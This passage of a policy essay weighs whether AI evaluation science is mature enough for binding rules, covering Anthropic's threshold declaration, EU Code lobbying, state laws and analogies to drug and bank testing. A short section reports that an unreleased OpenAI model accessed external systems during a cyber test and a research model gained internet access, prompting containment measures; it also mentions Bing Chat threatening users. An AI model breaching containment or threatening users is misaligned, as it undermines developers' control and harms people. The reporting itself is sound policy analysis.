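The wording also moved the burden of proof. For Opus 4, Anthropic had to apply safeguards unless it could show that the model was far enough below the threshold. Under the new policy, the threshold for automated research is met only when Anthropic determines that it is, so a case that nobody can settle counts as not met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes one such case that came close to the threshold. Anthropic's August report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, and METR calculated from the private version's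 figures that it was 1.97. In the policy's example, that would mean roughly a 76-fold gain in a year, against 81-fold for a factor of two. No existing measurement is precise enough to distinguish the two. METR thought it plausible that the threshold had been crossed by July, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that it had not.

On 10 November, Anthropic declared that the threshold had been met. Zinner reports that the declaration appeared in an amended prospectus for investors and was based on Anthropic's general pace of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of existing ones. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had judged, with uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the system card's judgment concerned a single model, while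 the prospectus addressed the direction of the company's research.

There is a good argument for acting on a forecast, because waiting for measurements could mean acting too late. Benchmarks show faster progress only after researchers have finished the work that caused it, and Anthropic disclosed on 2 November that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. But forecasts are harder for outsiders to check. METR listed forecasts for future models among the evidence that Anthropic's redactions kept it from discussing. Zinner points out that Anthropic's filing doesn't specify which models the company has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. A company selling shares also has legal reasons to err on the side of warning investors.

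The declaration does not require a pause. Anthropic's plan for this threshold includes ambitious security research, central records of all critical AI development, systematic tests of its models' behaviour and better adversarial testing of its safeguards. Its commitment to delay would apply mainly if it were clearly ahead of competitors, which is hard to establish while OpenAI and Google release models of similar strength. Anthropic must get an external review if its risk report on a model that crosses the threshold is heavily redacted. It based its determination on future models, so it is unclear whether any current model triggers this requirement. The company said it was still evaluating the implications.

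### OpenAI's pauses and safety cases

OpenAI, by contrast, paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in 2026, prompted by an incident during testing. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported on 19 August that an unreleased model had accessed external systems during an internal cyber test. OpenAI also tightened access across its research systems and began another version of its framework.

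The incident exposed a weakness in frameworks built around release. A model can do damage while its developer is still testing it, before anyone has decided which safeguards the public version needs. OpenAI's 2025 framework already partly addressed this by requiring safeguards during development for models at the Critical level. But a company learns that a model is Critical by testing it, so the test environment has to be secure before the company knows the result.

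In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, OpenAI disclosed a second incident, in which a research model gained limited internet access. After this, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. It then introduced safety cases and a review at each step from research to staff use to public release.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Developers use thresholds to check whether a model has a dangerous ability, but in a safety case they must explain why using the model would be acceptable. The reason may be that the model lacks the ability, that safeguards would stop misuse, or that the model can't reach anything it could harm. Anthropic borrowed from this method in its 2024 policy, and Google DeepMind made a safety case part of its pre-release review in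 2025.

The approach is useful while tests can't rule out many capabilities, because a developer can base more of its argument on containment. OpenAI now runs its frontier training without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the barriers. It can also stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Engineers can check such measures more directly than they can show what a model can't do. Containment offers much less protection once a model is on the market and connected to customers' email, files and software.

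## Did the companies contradict themselves?

On the public record, none of the large developers flatly contradicted itself, though Microsoft came close. It would seem odd for a company to use dangerous-capability evaluations to decide whether to release a model while telling lawmakers that such evaluations are immature, but most of the companies said something narrower.

### The accusation step by step

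The argument has three steps:

1. A company says that evaluations are too immature to support a legal duty.
2. Its safety framework makes release decisions depend on the same evaluations.
3. Tests that are good enough to decide whether a powerful model goes on sale are good enough for a law that makes companies run them.

A company that fits this description either doesn't believe what it told lawmakers or bases its own safety assurances on tests it distrusts.

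Published criticism of the companies contains parts of this argument, and *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready* (Caroli and Uuk, 2025) came closest to making all of it. Laura Caroli is a former adviser on AI policy in the European Parliament, and Risto Uuk heads EU policy at the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk. On 10 July 2025, hours before the Commission released the final Code, they wrote that "the rules reflect what many companies already do". They pointed out that many developers of systemic-risk models already followed the Seoul commitments and had published safety frameworks.

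That supports the second step. Caroli and Uuk were answering calls for delay based on missing and unclear rules, so they did not accuse anyone of contradicting themselves about the science. The 33 start-up founders and investors, for example, had complained that companies couldn't comply with rules that didn't yet exist in workable form.

Ten days earlier, in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) had argued more broadly that US companies' lobbying contradicted their claims to act in the public interest. They described a habit of "complain, then comply". They wrote that Google first said it could not handle requests under the EU's right to be forgotten, but now removes hundreds of thousands of items a year.

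Sources disagree on whether the rules matched existing practice. Caroli and Uuk report that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, acknowledged at the Paris summit in February 2025 that the Code largely corresponded to best practice. Küsters, in *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP*, warned that the Code might merely legitimise what companies already did. But AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* notes that several companies had no safety framework and that many included no safety evaluations in their model documentation. The Code probably resembled the practice of the most careful developers more than that of the average one. The accusation of contradiction applies only to companies whose frameworks depend on tests.

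### Did any developer reject a legal duty to evaluate?

No developer is known to have contradicted itself. The software association SIIA said that measurement science was in its infancy, but SIIA has no models to release. Microsoft called evaluation science nascent as an argument against mandatory external assessment, which is only one way to meet the duty.

In *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, a confidential joint paper, a group of model providers wrote that companies like them "should be required to do ongoing evaluations appropriate for model capability level", without onerous reporting. This position is nearly the opposite of the first step. Google's German subsidiary sent the paper to the digital ministry on 25 February 2025, according to the Lobbyregister entry.

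The paper doesn't name the companies behind it. Google presumably endorsed it. Microsoft may have helped write it, since one sentence about technical documentation also appears almost word for word in Microsoft's *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, from the same month. The shared wording doesn't prove that Microsoft agreed with the rest, and the providers warned that the paper might not fully express each company's views.

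### Are they the same tests?

The EU's Code of Practice requires developers to try to bring out a model's full capabilities when they test it, and for weapons and cyberattack risks they largely do so already. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares this requirement with what developers had reported about models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The reported methods include flexible limits on how much text a model could process in cyber tests, and five attempts at a question in weapons tests.

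The industry had also begun to write down shared methods. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) appeared in April, the same month as Microsoft's "nascent" paper. It covers how to choose training runs for fuller evaluation, which early signs point to a new capability, and how long testing realistically takes. Such guidance is evidence that developers could organise evaluations, but it doesn't establish that the results were accurate.

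The second step often fails for manipulation and discrimination. Microsoft's framework covers weapons, cyberattack and advanced autonomy but not manipulation, so Microsoft could say without contradicting itself that nobody can test a bare model for manipulation.

Microsoft's argument for that claim looks weaker when compared with the joint paper. In February, the providers wrote that discrimination depends largely on how companies build a model into their products, so testing the model alone reveals little about it. They wanted discrimination removed from the mandatory list but considered the redrafted manipulation risk an improvement. In April, in *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, Microsoft used almost the same sentence to object to the manipulation risk. The sentence may be true of both risks, since both depend on context, but its reuse suggests a stock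 argument more than a finding about how well either can be tested.

### Do the law and the frameworks need the same accuracy?

The law arguably relies less on test results than a company framework that makes a release depend on them. Article 55 sets no pass mark, and under the Code each company chooses its own danger levels. The law requires the company to run the test, act on the findings and explain itself to the AI Office. The third step is therefore plausible for a developer's internal tests.

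The charge of contradiction is less plausible if the frameworks use tests only as alarms. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post by someone who helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023, describes their first goal as creating "forcing functions", meaning pressure on a company to build safeguards before its models need them. A rough test can create that pressure. Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without establishing that the model was dangerous, so it did not need much confidence in the test.

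But developers also use tests to clear models. The February 2026 version of Microsoft's framework describes an assessment of leading indicators, based on the technical obstacles an attacker would face, that serves to "rule out certain scenarios early". Evaluations are least dependable when used to rule out danger, especially for the strongest models. This gives some force to the second half of the dilemma, that if the science is nascent, customers should treat such clearances with caution too.

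The scores in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* partly support both sides. A company that adopted every best practice already in use among the twelve developers would score 75 per cent on risk governance but only 39 per cent on risk analysis and evaluation. One explanation is that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, while risk analysis needs methods that researchers are still developing. This fits what the companies said about the science. But the median company scored 17 per cent on risk analysis, less than half of what it could have scored by using its competitors' methods.

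### What the companies could answer

A company can revise a voluntary policy in weeks, whereas changing a law takes years. Anthropic made a version of this point in July 2025, when it announced that it would sign the Code and wrote that it had refined its policy several times in nearly two years. Its example was the latest change to its security standard, which it had narrowed eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4. The example also illustrates the danger of quick revision, because a company can use the same freedom to relax inconvenient rules. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that some commitments had become weaker without clear justification. The speed of revision is also a better argument against fixed methods than against the duty itself, since the Code lets developers update their methods and frameworks.

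Another answer is that an inconclusive test can be enough reason for a company to add safeguards but not for a regulator to penalise it, because a company can err towards caution while a regulator has to prove a breach. Suppose that a missed danger would do a hundred times as much harm as unnecessary safeguards, and that the safeguards work. A company should then add them whenever it thinks the chance of danger is above 1 per cent. A regulator that fined a company over a 1 per cent chance of wrongdoing would lose in court.

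This is a good reply to any rule that would punish a company for releasing a dangerous model, but it is weaker against the evaluation duty. Under that duty, the Commission would have to show that a developer intentionally or negligently failed to evaluate properly. Records can show much of this, including whether the staff ran the tests, which tools they gave the model and what they did about bad results. The reply is somewhat stronger when the dispute is over whether a method was state of the art, because qualified experts may disagree.

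Fines may also change what companies report. An engineer can candidly write "we can't rule this out" in a voluntary report, but in a report to a regulator the same sentence might become evidence against the company. Lawyers could respond by making the reports blander, and managers by ordering fewer probing tests. *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, which came from providers, made a related point about publicity. It opposed letting outside assessors publish results because this "could disincentivize necessary cooperation".

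Fines may make companies less candid, but when reporting was voluntary, companies did not write some reports at all, such as the evaluations that AI Frontiers found missing. Fines can also encourage testing, since skipping a required evaluation is a breach. The Commission has only been able to fine model providers since August 2026, so there is little evidence yet about which effect is stronger.

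Microsoft's main reply concerned the skill of outside assessors. A company may trust its own staff's tests and still doubt those of outsiders, who know the model less well and for whom no agreed qualifications exist. The third step therefore fails for external assessment.

However, outsiders lack access partly because developers choose to withhold it. The joint paper's endorsers called it a "red line" to give third-party evaluators unrestricted access or a view of a model's internal workings. They wanted to limit outsiders to an API, an interface for sending the model requests and reading its answers. They had security reasons, since wider access makes theft easier. But a company that withholds access can't fairly fault testers for not knowing what that access would have shown them.

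Some outsiders do have the skills. ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* reports that in 2026 Microsoft agreed to work with government testing bodies in the US and UK. The US work includes developing shared datasets and procedures for evaluation, the kind of groundwork Microsoft had complained was missing. But two government bodies can't test every model, so the shortage of assessors that Microsoft described in 2025 may well have been real.

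The most persuasive answer is that a company can object to one prescribed method without objecting to evaluation, just as a doctor can oppose a law requiring a particular scan without opposing diagnosis. Microsoft and the joint paper both make this kind of objection.

It matters, though, how much testing would have been left for anyone else to check. Besides making external assessment optional, the providers behind the joint paper wanted to:

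- replace the description of all tests and results in the technical documentation with a general statement about any testing done
- drop the assessments of whether a company was following its own framework
- repeat evaluations only after material changes to a model, instead of every six months
- leave publication of external results to the provider

A separate measure before deployment also seemed unnecessary to them if a provider was already addressing systemic risk during training. That is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's argument in April that evaluations after training give a much clearer picture of a model's risks. Each request has a reason behind it, and some are sensible. Repeating every test on an unchanged model, for example, may waste staff time. Together, the requests form a coherent position, but they would have left companies with a duty to evaluate while giving outsiders few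 ways to check how well they had done it, so outsiders would have had to take a great deal on trust.

### The companies one by one

Microsoft comes closest to fitting the argument's description. It called the science nascent while its own framework relied on capability tests, and it cited the lack of standards only where that supported lighter duties. But it never asked to be exempted from the duty to evaluate, and it signed the Code when it still included external evaluation. The evidence supports accusing Microsoft of selective reasoning, but not of contradicting itself.

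Google didn't claim in its two short papers that evaluation is immature. In *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, it called some of the draft's safety requirements "technically unsound", but didn't say which ones or why. A clearer mismatch is that Google submitted a joint paper expressing doubts about a separate measure before deployment, while Google DeepMind's own framework provides for a safety review before release. This isn't a contradiction either, because a company may choose to do something it doesn't think the law should require. When Google signed the Code, Alphabet's Kent Walker said the final version came closer to supporting Europe's economic goals but might still slow AI development (Kroet, 2025).

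OpenAI and Amazon both signed, and neither is known to have objected publicly on scientific grounds. OpenAI did say in 2023 that the science fell short, but it treated this as a reason to adopt a framework. Unless the companies raised scientific objections in their confidential comments, the accusation that they contradicted themselves has no basis.

Anthropic signed the Code while admitting the limits of its tests. In its July 2025 announcement, it wrote that the industry was "still developing best practices for assessing the systemic risks identified in the Code". Earlier that year, its associate general counsel, Ronan Davy, told a conference in Dublin that there would be ambiguity under the AI Act "and that's OK" (IAPP, 2025). Anthropic did not contradict itself, because it accepted a legal duty despite the uncertainty. However, it said in 2026 that its tests could not settle whether some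 models had passed its thresholds, which limits how much reassurance anyone can take from those tests.

Meta published a framework in February 2025 and refused to sign the Code in July, so it appears inconsistent. It had written in the framework that evaluation science couldn't yet provide definitive measures of risk, but it gave other reasons for refusing. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025) reports legal uncertainty and overreach, and The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty* adds a concern about slower AI progress in Europe. Nemitz and Oueslati criticise Meta for announcing its refusal months before the text was final. If they are right, Meta prejudged the Code, which is a different fault from contradicting itself.

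xAI did the reverse of what the accusation would predict. It accepted the one chapter that requires evaluations and rejected the others. The weakness of xAI's position lies in its practice, including a framework that arrived late and that independent reviewers rated poorly.

Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, signed the letter of 3 July asking for a two-year pause, and Mistral also signed the Code. A company can ask for more time, fail to get it and then take the best available route to compliance. Caroli and Uuk found a different tension, between the letter and Mensch's public statement three months earlier that regulation was not Europe's problem. Nemitz and Oueslati add that he had blamed fragmented markets and slow adoption of AI instead. He may have changed his mind or seen the two-year pause as a separate question. None of these statements concerned the reliability of evaluations.

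### Why a contradiction would not prove that the tests work

Suppose leaked minutes showed a company telling the drafters that bioweapons tests were worthless, while it told customers that the same tests proved its model safe. At least one of those statements would be false, but readers couldn't tell which from the contradiction alone. The company might have exaggerated the tests' weakness to avoid regulation, or their strength to sell the model.

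If a company had been dishonest with a ministry, lawmakers would have good reason to discount its claims about what was feasible and to ask people with less at stake. Its dishonesty would not change the quality of the tests, though, because a missing tool or a badly worded question makes a result unreliable either way.

The "complain, then comply" pattern doesn't establish whether risk evaluation is mature enough for binding rules either. Anyone can count the items Google removes from its search results, so compliance there shows that the task was possible. A developer that runs every required evaluation on time has shown that it can run them, but not that they would have caught a dangerous model. If the company had been overstating the evaluations' strength to customers, regulators would have more reason to want someone else to check.

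## Should binding rules wait until the science settles?

Unsettled science is a good reason to delay a rule that would ban every model above a fixed score, but not to delay a duty to test models and report the results. The companies' motives don't matter here, because a self-interested argument can still be right.

### What early rules can get wrong

A law can keep a bad method in use. Before the 2008 financial crisis, US supervisors ran stress tests on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored mortgage companies, to see whether they could survive a downturn. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, recalled in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* that the tests became formulaic and missed the growing danger (Barr, 2025).

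AI tests go out of date faster than mortgage models. If a committee had settled on a virology exam in 2024, developers might still be running it, although the strongest models now pass most quick biology tests. The AI Act reduces this risk by requiring state-of-the-art evaluation instead of naming a test. A harmonised standard could still lock in an outdated test, because a company that follows the standard has little legal reason to try anything better.

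A passed test can also make people careless. Suppose 10 of 100 models are dangerous, and a test catches 8 of them but wrongly flags 9 of the 90 safe ones. Of the 83 models that pass, 2 are dangerous, so a model that passes has about a 2.4 per cent chance of being dangerous, down from 10 per cent before the test. The result is useful, but a customer who treats it as an official guarantee may drop other precautions.

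Testing duties take up experts' time too, as Microsoft argued about frequent reports. Documenting old tests leaves experts less time to design better ones. Lawmakers can meet much of this objection by asking for fewer reports. Over several years, compulsory testing should also give more people a reason to become evaluators.

Evaluation is a greater financial burden for small companies, because a trial with human participants costs about the same whoever runs it. California's SB 53 limits its main duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The AI Act has no revenue threshold, so a small company that trains a large enough model has to evaluate it. But a model's danger doesn't depend on its developer's revenue. Californian lawmakers acknowledged in the law's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that smaller developers' models may also pose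 catastrophic risks in the future.

### What waiting can cost

The first International AI Safety Report called this choice an "evidence dilemma", as Bommasani, Singer and colleagues recount in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Early measures may prove useless or unnecessary, while waiting for stronger evidence "could leave society unprepared". Waiting too long is the harder mistake to correct, because lawmakers can repeal an unneeded reporting duty but can't undo an epidemic.

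A record without disasters is weak evidence of safety when disasters are rare. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew successfully nine times before it broke apart in 1986. Nine successes in a row are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a failure rate as high as 28 per cent per flight (1 − 0.05^(1/9)).

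Bommasani and colleagues add that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would cause extensive harm. But the comparison overstates what AI researchers can predict. Physicists can calculate the effects of a bomb, while nobody can calculate what a new model will enable a novice to do. Theory can justify looking for a danger in AI, but it can seldom establish how large the danger is.

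Developers hold much of the evidence that might settle the question. In February 2023, Microsoft released Bing Chat, a search assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Casper and colleagues point out that Microsoft fixed the product but never published a report on what had gone wrong, although other researchers could have learned from one. They also quote a lawyers' guide that warns companies against putting dangers in writing, because an opponent could use the documents in court. Without a duty to document risks, a company may be legally safer if its engineers write less down.

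Waiting helps only if somebody uses the time to improve the tests. Developers have their own reasons to do this, but less reason to share results that make their products look dangerous.

### The dispute over "evidence-based" policy

In 2024, seventeen academics, including first author Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, called for AI policy informed by scientific understanding. They wrote that if lawmakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence for the risks it addresses should meet a high standard. Casper and colleagues replied that setting the standard too high makes the missing evidence harder to get.

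Casper and colleagues base their reply on a distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, and process rules, which limit how they go about it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, while a required nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they draw the opposite conclusion about process rules because these produce information. They list 15 process measures, including model registration, internal and third-party risk assessments, and incident reports. By their count in February 2025, the EU had nine in full and five in part, more than any other jurisdiction they compared.

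The distinction is useful but not always sharp. A duty to submit to outside testing is a process rule, yet it works like a temporary ban if the only qualified testers are busy for six months. Casper and colleagues call the cost of covering a company by mistake "practically negligible", but their example is registering a model, which takes some paperwork. A laboratory trial could cost a small company a good part of its budget. They answer the complaint that the duties are too burdensome by saying that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already committed to the most demanding ones. That is a fair answer to those three companies, but it doesn't address the burden on a new competitor.

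A more serious objection is that a duty to test produces little evidence if the tests are uninformative. A regulator could not learn which model is dangerous from a hundred reports on an exam that every model passes. The reports would still show which methods developers use and where their results differ, which outsiders often can't see now. This is a reason to require developers to describe their methods along with their scores.

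Casper and colleagues also discuss the fear that reports will lead to stricter rules. They reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded lawmakers. That is reassuring if the information is accurate, but a badly designed test could persuade lawmakers of a danger that doesn't exist.

Other sceptics reject the estimates themselves. Casper and colleagues quote Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, who argue that there are no past data to calibrate predictions about the risk from artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at nearly all mental tasks). This is a good argument against a rule that depends on such a prediction, and also a reason to start collecting data.

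The dispute was partly about motives. Casper and colleagues compared calls for more evidence to the tobacco industry's delaying tactics, and noted that five of the seventeen academics had industry ties that their article did not disclose. The comparison is a fair warning about who gains from delay, but it can't show that a particular doubt about AI is unfounded. Bommasani and colleagues also used the histories of tobacco and oil, but stressed that AI companies' motives may differ.

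The two camps shared some ground on how immature evaluation was. Five of the seventeen academics, including Bommasani and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, worked on the California report of June 2025. It describes evaluation techniques as "nascent and ad hoc", much as Microsoft had done two months earlier, but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It recommends more disclosure, third-party evaluation, whistleblower protection and reporting of harmful incidents because the evidence is thin. Governor Gavin Newsom had requested the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed a stricter AI bill, arguing that policy must rest on "empirical evidence and science". A year later he signed SB 53, whose findings cite the report.

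### What EU courts require for precaution

In EU law, the precautionary principle lets public authorities protect people from a risk that scientists have not yet proved. Janssen and van Asselt note that the principle has no universally accepted definition. Under the best-known version, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage.

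The leading example concerns animal feed. For decades, farmers had given livestock small doses of antibiotics to make them grow faster, and many scientists feared that this would breed resistant bacteria that could spread to people. In December 1998, the Council of the EU banned four of these antibiotics, including virginiamycin, which only Pfizer produced. Five months earlier, the EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition had advised that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, which had raised the alarm. The committee wrote that a full risk assessment was impossible without figures on how much resistance passed from livestock to people.

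Pfizer sued, and in September 2002 the EU's Court of First Instance upheld the ban in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (T-13/99). It set out what an authority must do before relying on precaution, as summarised by Segnana (2002), in *The Precautionary Principle*, and in the court's press release, which appears in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002):

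- The authority needs no conclusive proof that the risk is real or serious, but it can't act on "mere conjecture".
- It must first obtain as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allow, based on excellent, independent and transparent advice.
- It then decides how much risk society should accept, which is a political decision. It can't insist on zero risk.
- It may depart from its scientific committee's opinion if it gives reasons of comparable scientific quality.

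Pfizer objected that the studies behind the ban gave no definitive answer. According to Segnana, the court held that the institutions did not have to wait for more research before deciding. The precautionary principle would have no purpose if they had to wait for the harm to occur.

The argument for postponing AI rules until the science matures resembles the one Pfizer lost. A duty to evaluate is also much milder than the ban Pfizer challenged, because it takes some of a developer's time and money but doesn't close an EU market to it. A court that upheld that ban would probably not strike down a testing duty just because the tests are imperfect.

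The judgment also gives lawmakers a reason to require evaluations early. To order a company to withdraw a model, the Commission would need more than conjecture, and much of its evidence would have to come from evaluations. Without them, the Commission would find it harder to act lawfully against a dangerous model, and it could more easily act against a safe one arbitrarily. Leonelli, in *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise*, treats the principle as a limit on the institutions' broad discretion, so it protects companies too.

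The EU's approach to AI fits the judgment badly in one respect. The court left the choice of acceptable risk to public authorities because scientists have no political responsibility. Under the Code, each company chooses its own danger levels, though companies have no political responsibility either. The AI Office can question a company's choice, but the EU has not yet defined how much risk from these models is acceptable.

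### Medicines

US law required safety tests of medicines before the methods had matured. In 1937, a liquid antibacterial medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than a hundred people. The next year, Congress required manufacturers to use whatever methods were reasonably applicable to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. The streptomycin study that historians often call the first modern randomised trial appeared ten years later, and Congress did not require controlled studies of effectiveness until 1962.

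The 1938 wording resembles the AI Act's "state of the art" because both require companies to use current methods, so the standard rises as methods improve. Congress acted only after a disaster, but it did so without waiting for the science to settle.

The comparison with drug trials fails because doctors in a trial give patients the actual medicine and record what happens to them, while AI testers have to infer the danger from substitute tasks. A drug's chemistry also stays the same after approval, but users keep finding new ways to get more out of a model. And a US drug company needs the regulator's approval before it can sell a drug, whereas the AI Act does not require developers to get approval before they sell a model.

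Microsoft examined medicines and seven other fields in *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* (2025), using case studies written by independent experts. It published its first lessons on 23 June 2025, the same day it sent the German economics ministry its paper on which models the rules should cover. Microsoft concluded that strict testing before sale, as in medicines, aviation and nuclear power, gives strong assurance but is expensive and slow to adapt. Such systems often followed well-documented failures and rely on decades of detailed standards. The experts also warned that, for medicines, focusing on tests before sale may weaken monitoring afterwards.

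In cybersecurity and banking, Microsoft found that regulators may use tests more to learn about risks than to trigger penalties. That model would suit the company better than compulsory approval. Still, its published lessons are about making tests more rigorous, standardised and easy to interpret, and they contain no call to postpone testing until the methods are ready.

### Bank stress tests

US regulators improvised their first stress test of the big banks in early 2009, during the financial crisis. Feldberg (2024), who covered several of the banks as a Federal Reserve analyst, called the exercise "a revelation and a revolution". Regulators imagined a recession worse than forecasters expected and estimated how much each of 19 institutions would lose in it and how much capital (shareholders' money that absorbs losses) it would need. They then published each bank's results. Ten institutions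 had to raise a combined $75 billion, and nine of them found private investors within six months.

The Federal Reserve later improved its methods by building its own models, basing its scenarios on historical data and adding scenarios for other kinds of crisis. The large banks' main capital ratio has risen from roughly 5 per cent to at least 12 per cent, and Barr gives the tests part of the credit.

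The banks' experience also supports the worry about fixed pass marks. In 2020, the Federal Reserve tied each bank's capital requirement directly to its test result. Barr says some banks had already bought cheap insurance against a recession much like the one in the test. This cut their projected losses by billions of dollars, but they could not have afforded to keep renewing it in a real downturn. He wants to separate the tests from binding capital requirements and raise the requirements by other means, so that supervisors can change the tests freely.

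Barr's position is still disputed. Bank associations sued in December 2024 for more say over the stress-test models, and the Federal Reserve's board proposed to publish them, though Barr voted against it. The banks have a point, because a company should be able to find out how a test works if it determines the company's costs. Systemic Risk Centre (2026) favours more disclosure in general but warns that too much encourages strategic behaviour. For AI, the forum post *What we can learn from stress testing for AI regulation* recommends keeping the details of evaluations from developers, who might otherwise design models to pass the evaluations. This is hard while developers write and run most of the tests themselves.

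The 2009 regulators also had advantages that the AI Office lacks. They had long records of how loans fail in recessions, while nobody has comparable records of AI-assisted attacks. Judge explains in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, the banking case study for Microsoft, that Congress had also already provided $700 billion, which the Treasury could use to rescue any bank that failed the test and could not raise enough money privately. Regulators could therefore publish bad results without setting off a collapse. A rescue fund cannot make a dangerous model safe, so its developer has to add safeguards that work, restrict access or withdraw it.

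### Four kinds of duty

How much the science matters depends on how a law uses test results. The table below lists four kinds of duty, starting with the one that has the least need for reliable tests.

| Duty | What has to be reliable | What happens if the test is poor | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Records of what the developer promised and did | The developer faithfully runs a weak test | California, New York, Illinois |
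| Test by the state of the art | Experts' judgment of the best available methods | Wasted effort and some false reassurance | AI Act |
| Submit to outside testing | The testers' skill, independence and access | Outsiders repeat the developer's errors or expose them | The Code, with exceptions |
| Meet a fixed pass mark | The score itself | The law bans safe models and clears dangerous ones | None of these |

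In the earlier example of 100 models, a pass mark would ban 8 dangerous models and 9 safe ones, and officially clear the other 2 dangerous ones. If the law only required developers to report their results, the same test would give the regulator 17 models to examine more closely. The error rates are the same in both cases, but errors do much less damage when someone can still correct them.

Outside testing ranks above state-of-the-art testing because it requires enough competent, independent people rather than much better tests. When two teams get different results from the same model, they learn that at least one of their methods is unreliable, which a developer working alone might never discover.

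#### The state laws

SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a framework for catastrophic risks, such as a model's help with a weapon that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. The developer chooses its own thresholds but must describe how it sets and assesses them. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. The law does not name a test or set a minimum standard for one, so it can work with immature science. Its weakness is that a company can make compliance easier by promising less. A developer can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

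The California legislature gave a practical reason for making frameworks compulsory. According to AGORA's copy of the law, the legislature found that the major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. Neither state requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

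Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed in July 2026, largely follows the other two laws but adds a yearly audit from 2028. Cooley (2026) suggests that the act may begin a new phase of regulation, in which outsiders verify what companies disclose. But the law requires only "an independent audit of compliance" with its section on frameworks, as quoted by DLA Piper (2026). An auditor can find that a developer skipped a biology test it had promised to run, but does not have to decide whether the test would have detected a dangerous model.

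The Illinois audit therefore belongs with the framework duties in the table, even though outsiders carry it out. It depends more on good record-keeping than on good evaluation science. The bill text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other and bars payment that depends on the findings. Auditors see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, far below the AI Act's maximum for a large company.

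#### The AI Act and the Code

The AI Act depends more on the science than the state laws do, because a developer can't satisfy Article 55 by following a weak framework of its own. The AI Office may also disagree with the developer about which methods are state of the art. The Code adds a framework and outside testing, but it makes an exception for developers who search for outside testers and find none, which deals with the shortage of testers without delaying the rules for everyone.

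The case for waiting is strongest for a fixed pass mark on dangerous capabilities, and none of these laws sets one. Fixed requirements for safeguards could come sooner because an inspector can check some safeguards directly, for example by timing how quickly a company can halt a running model.
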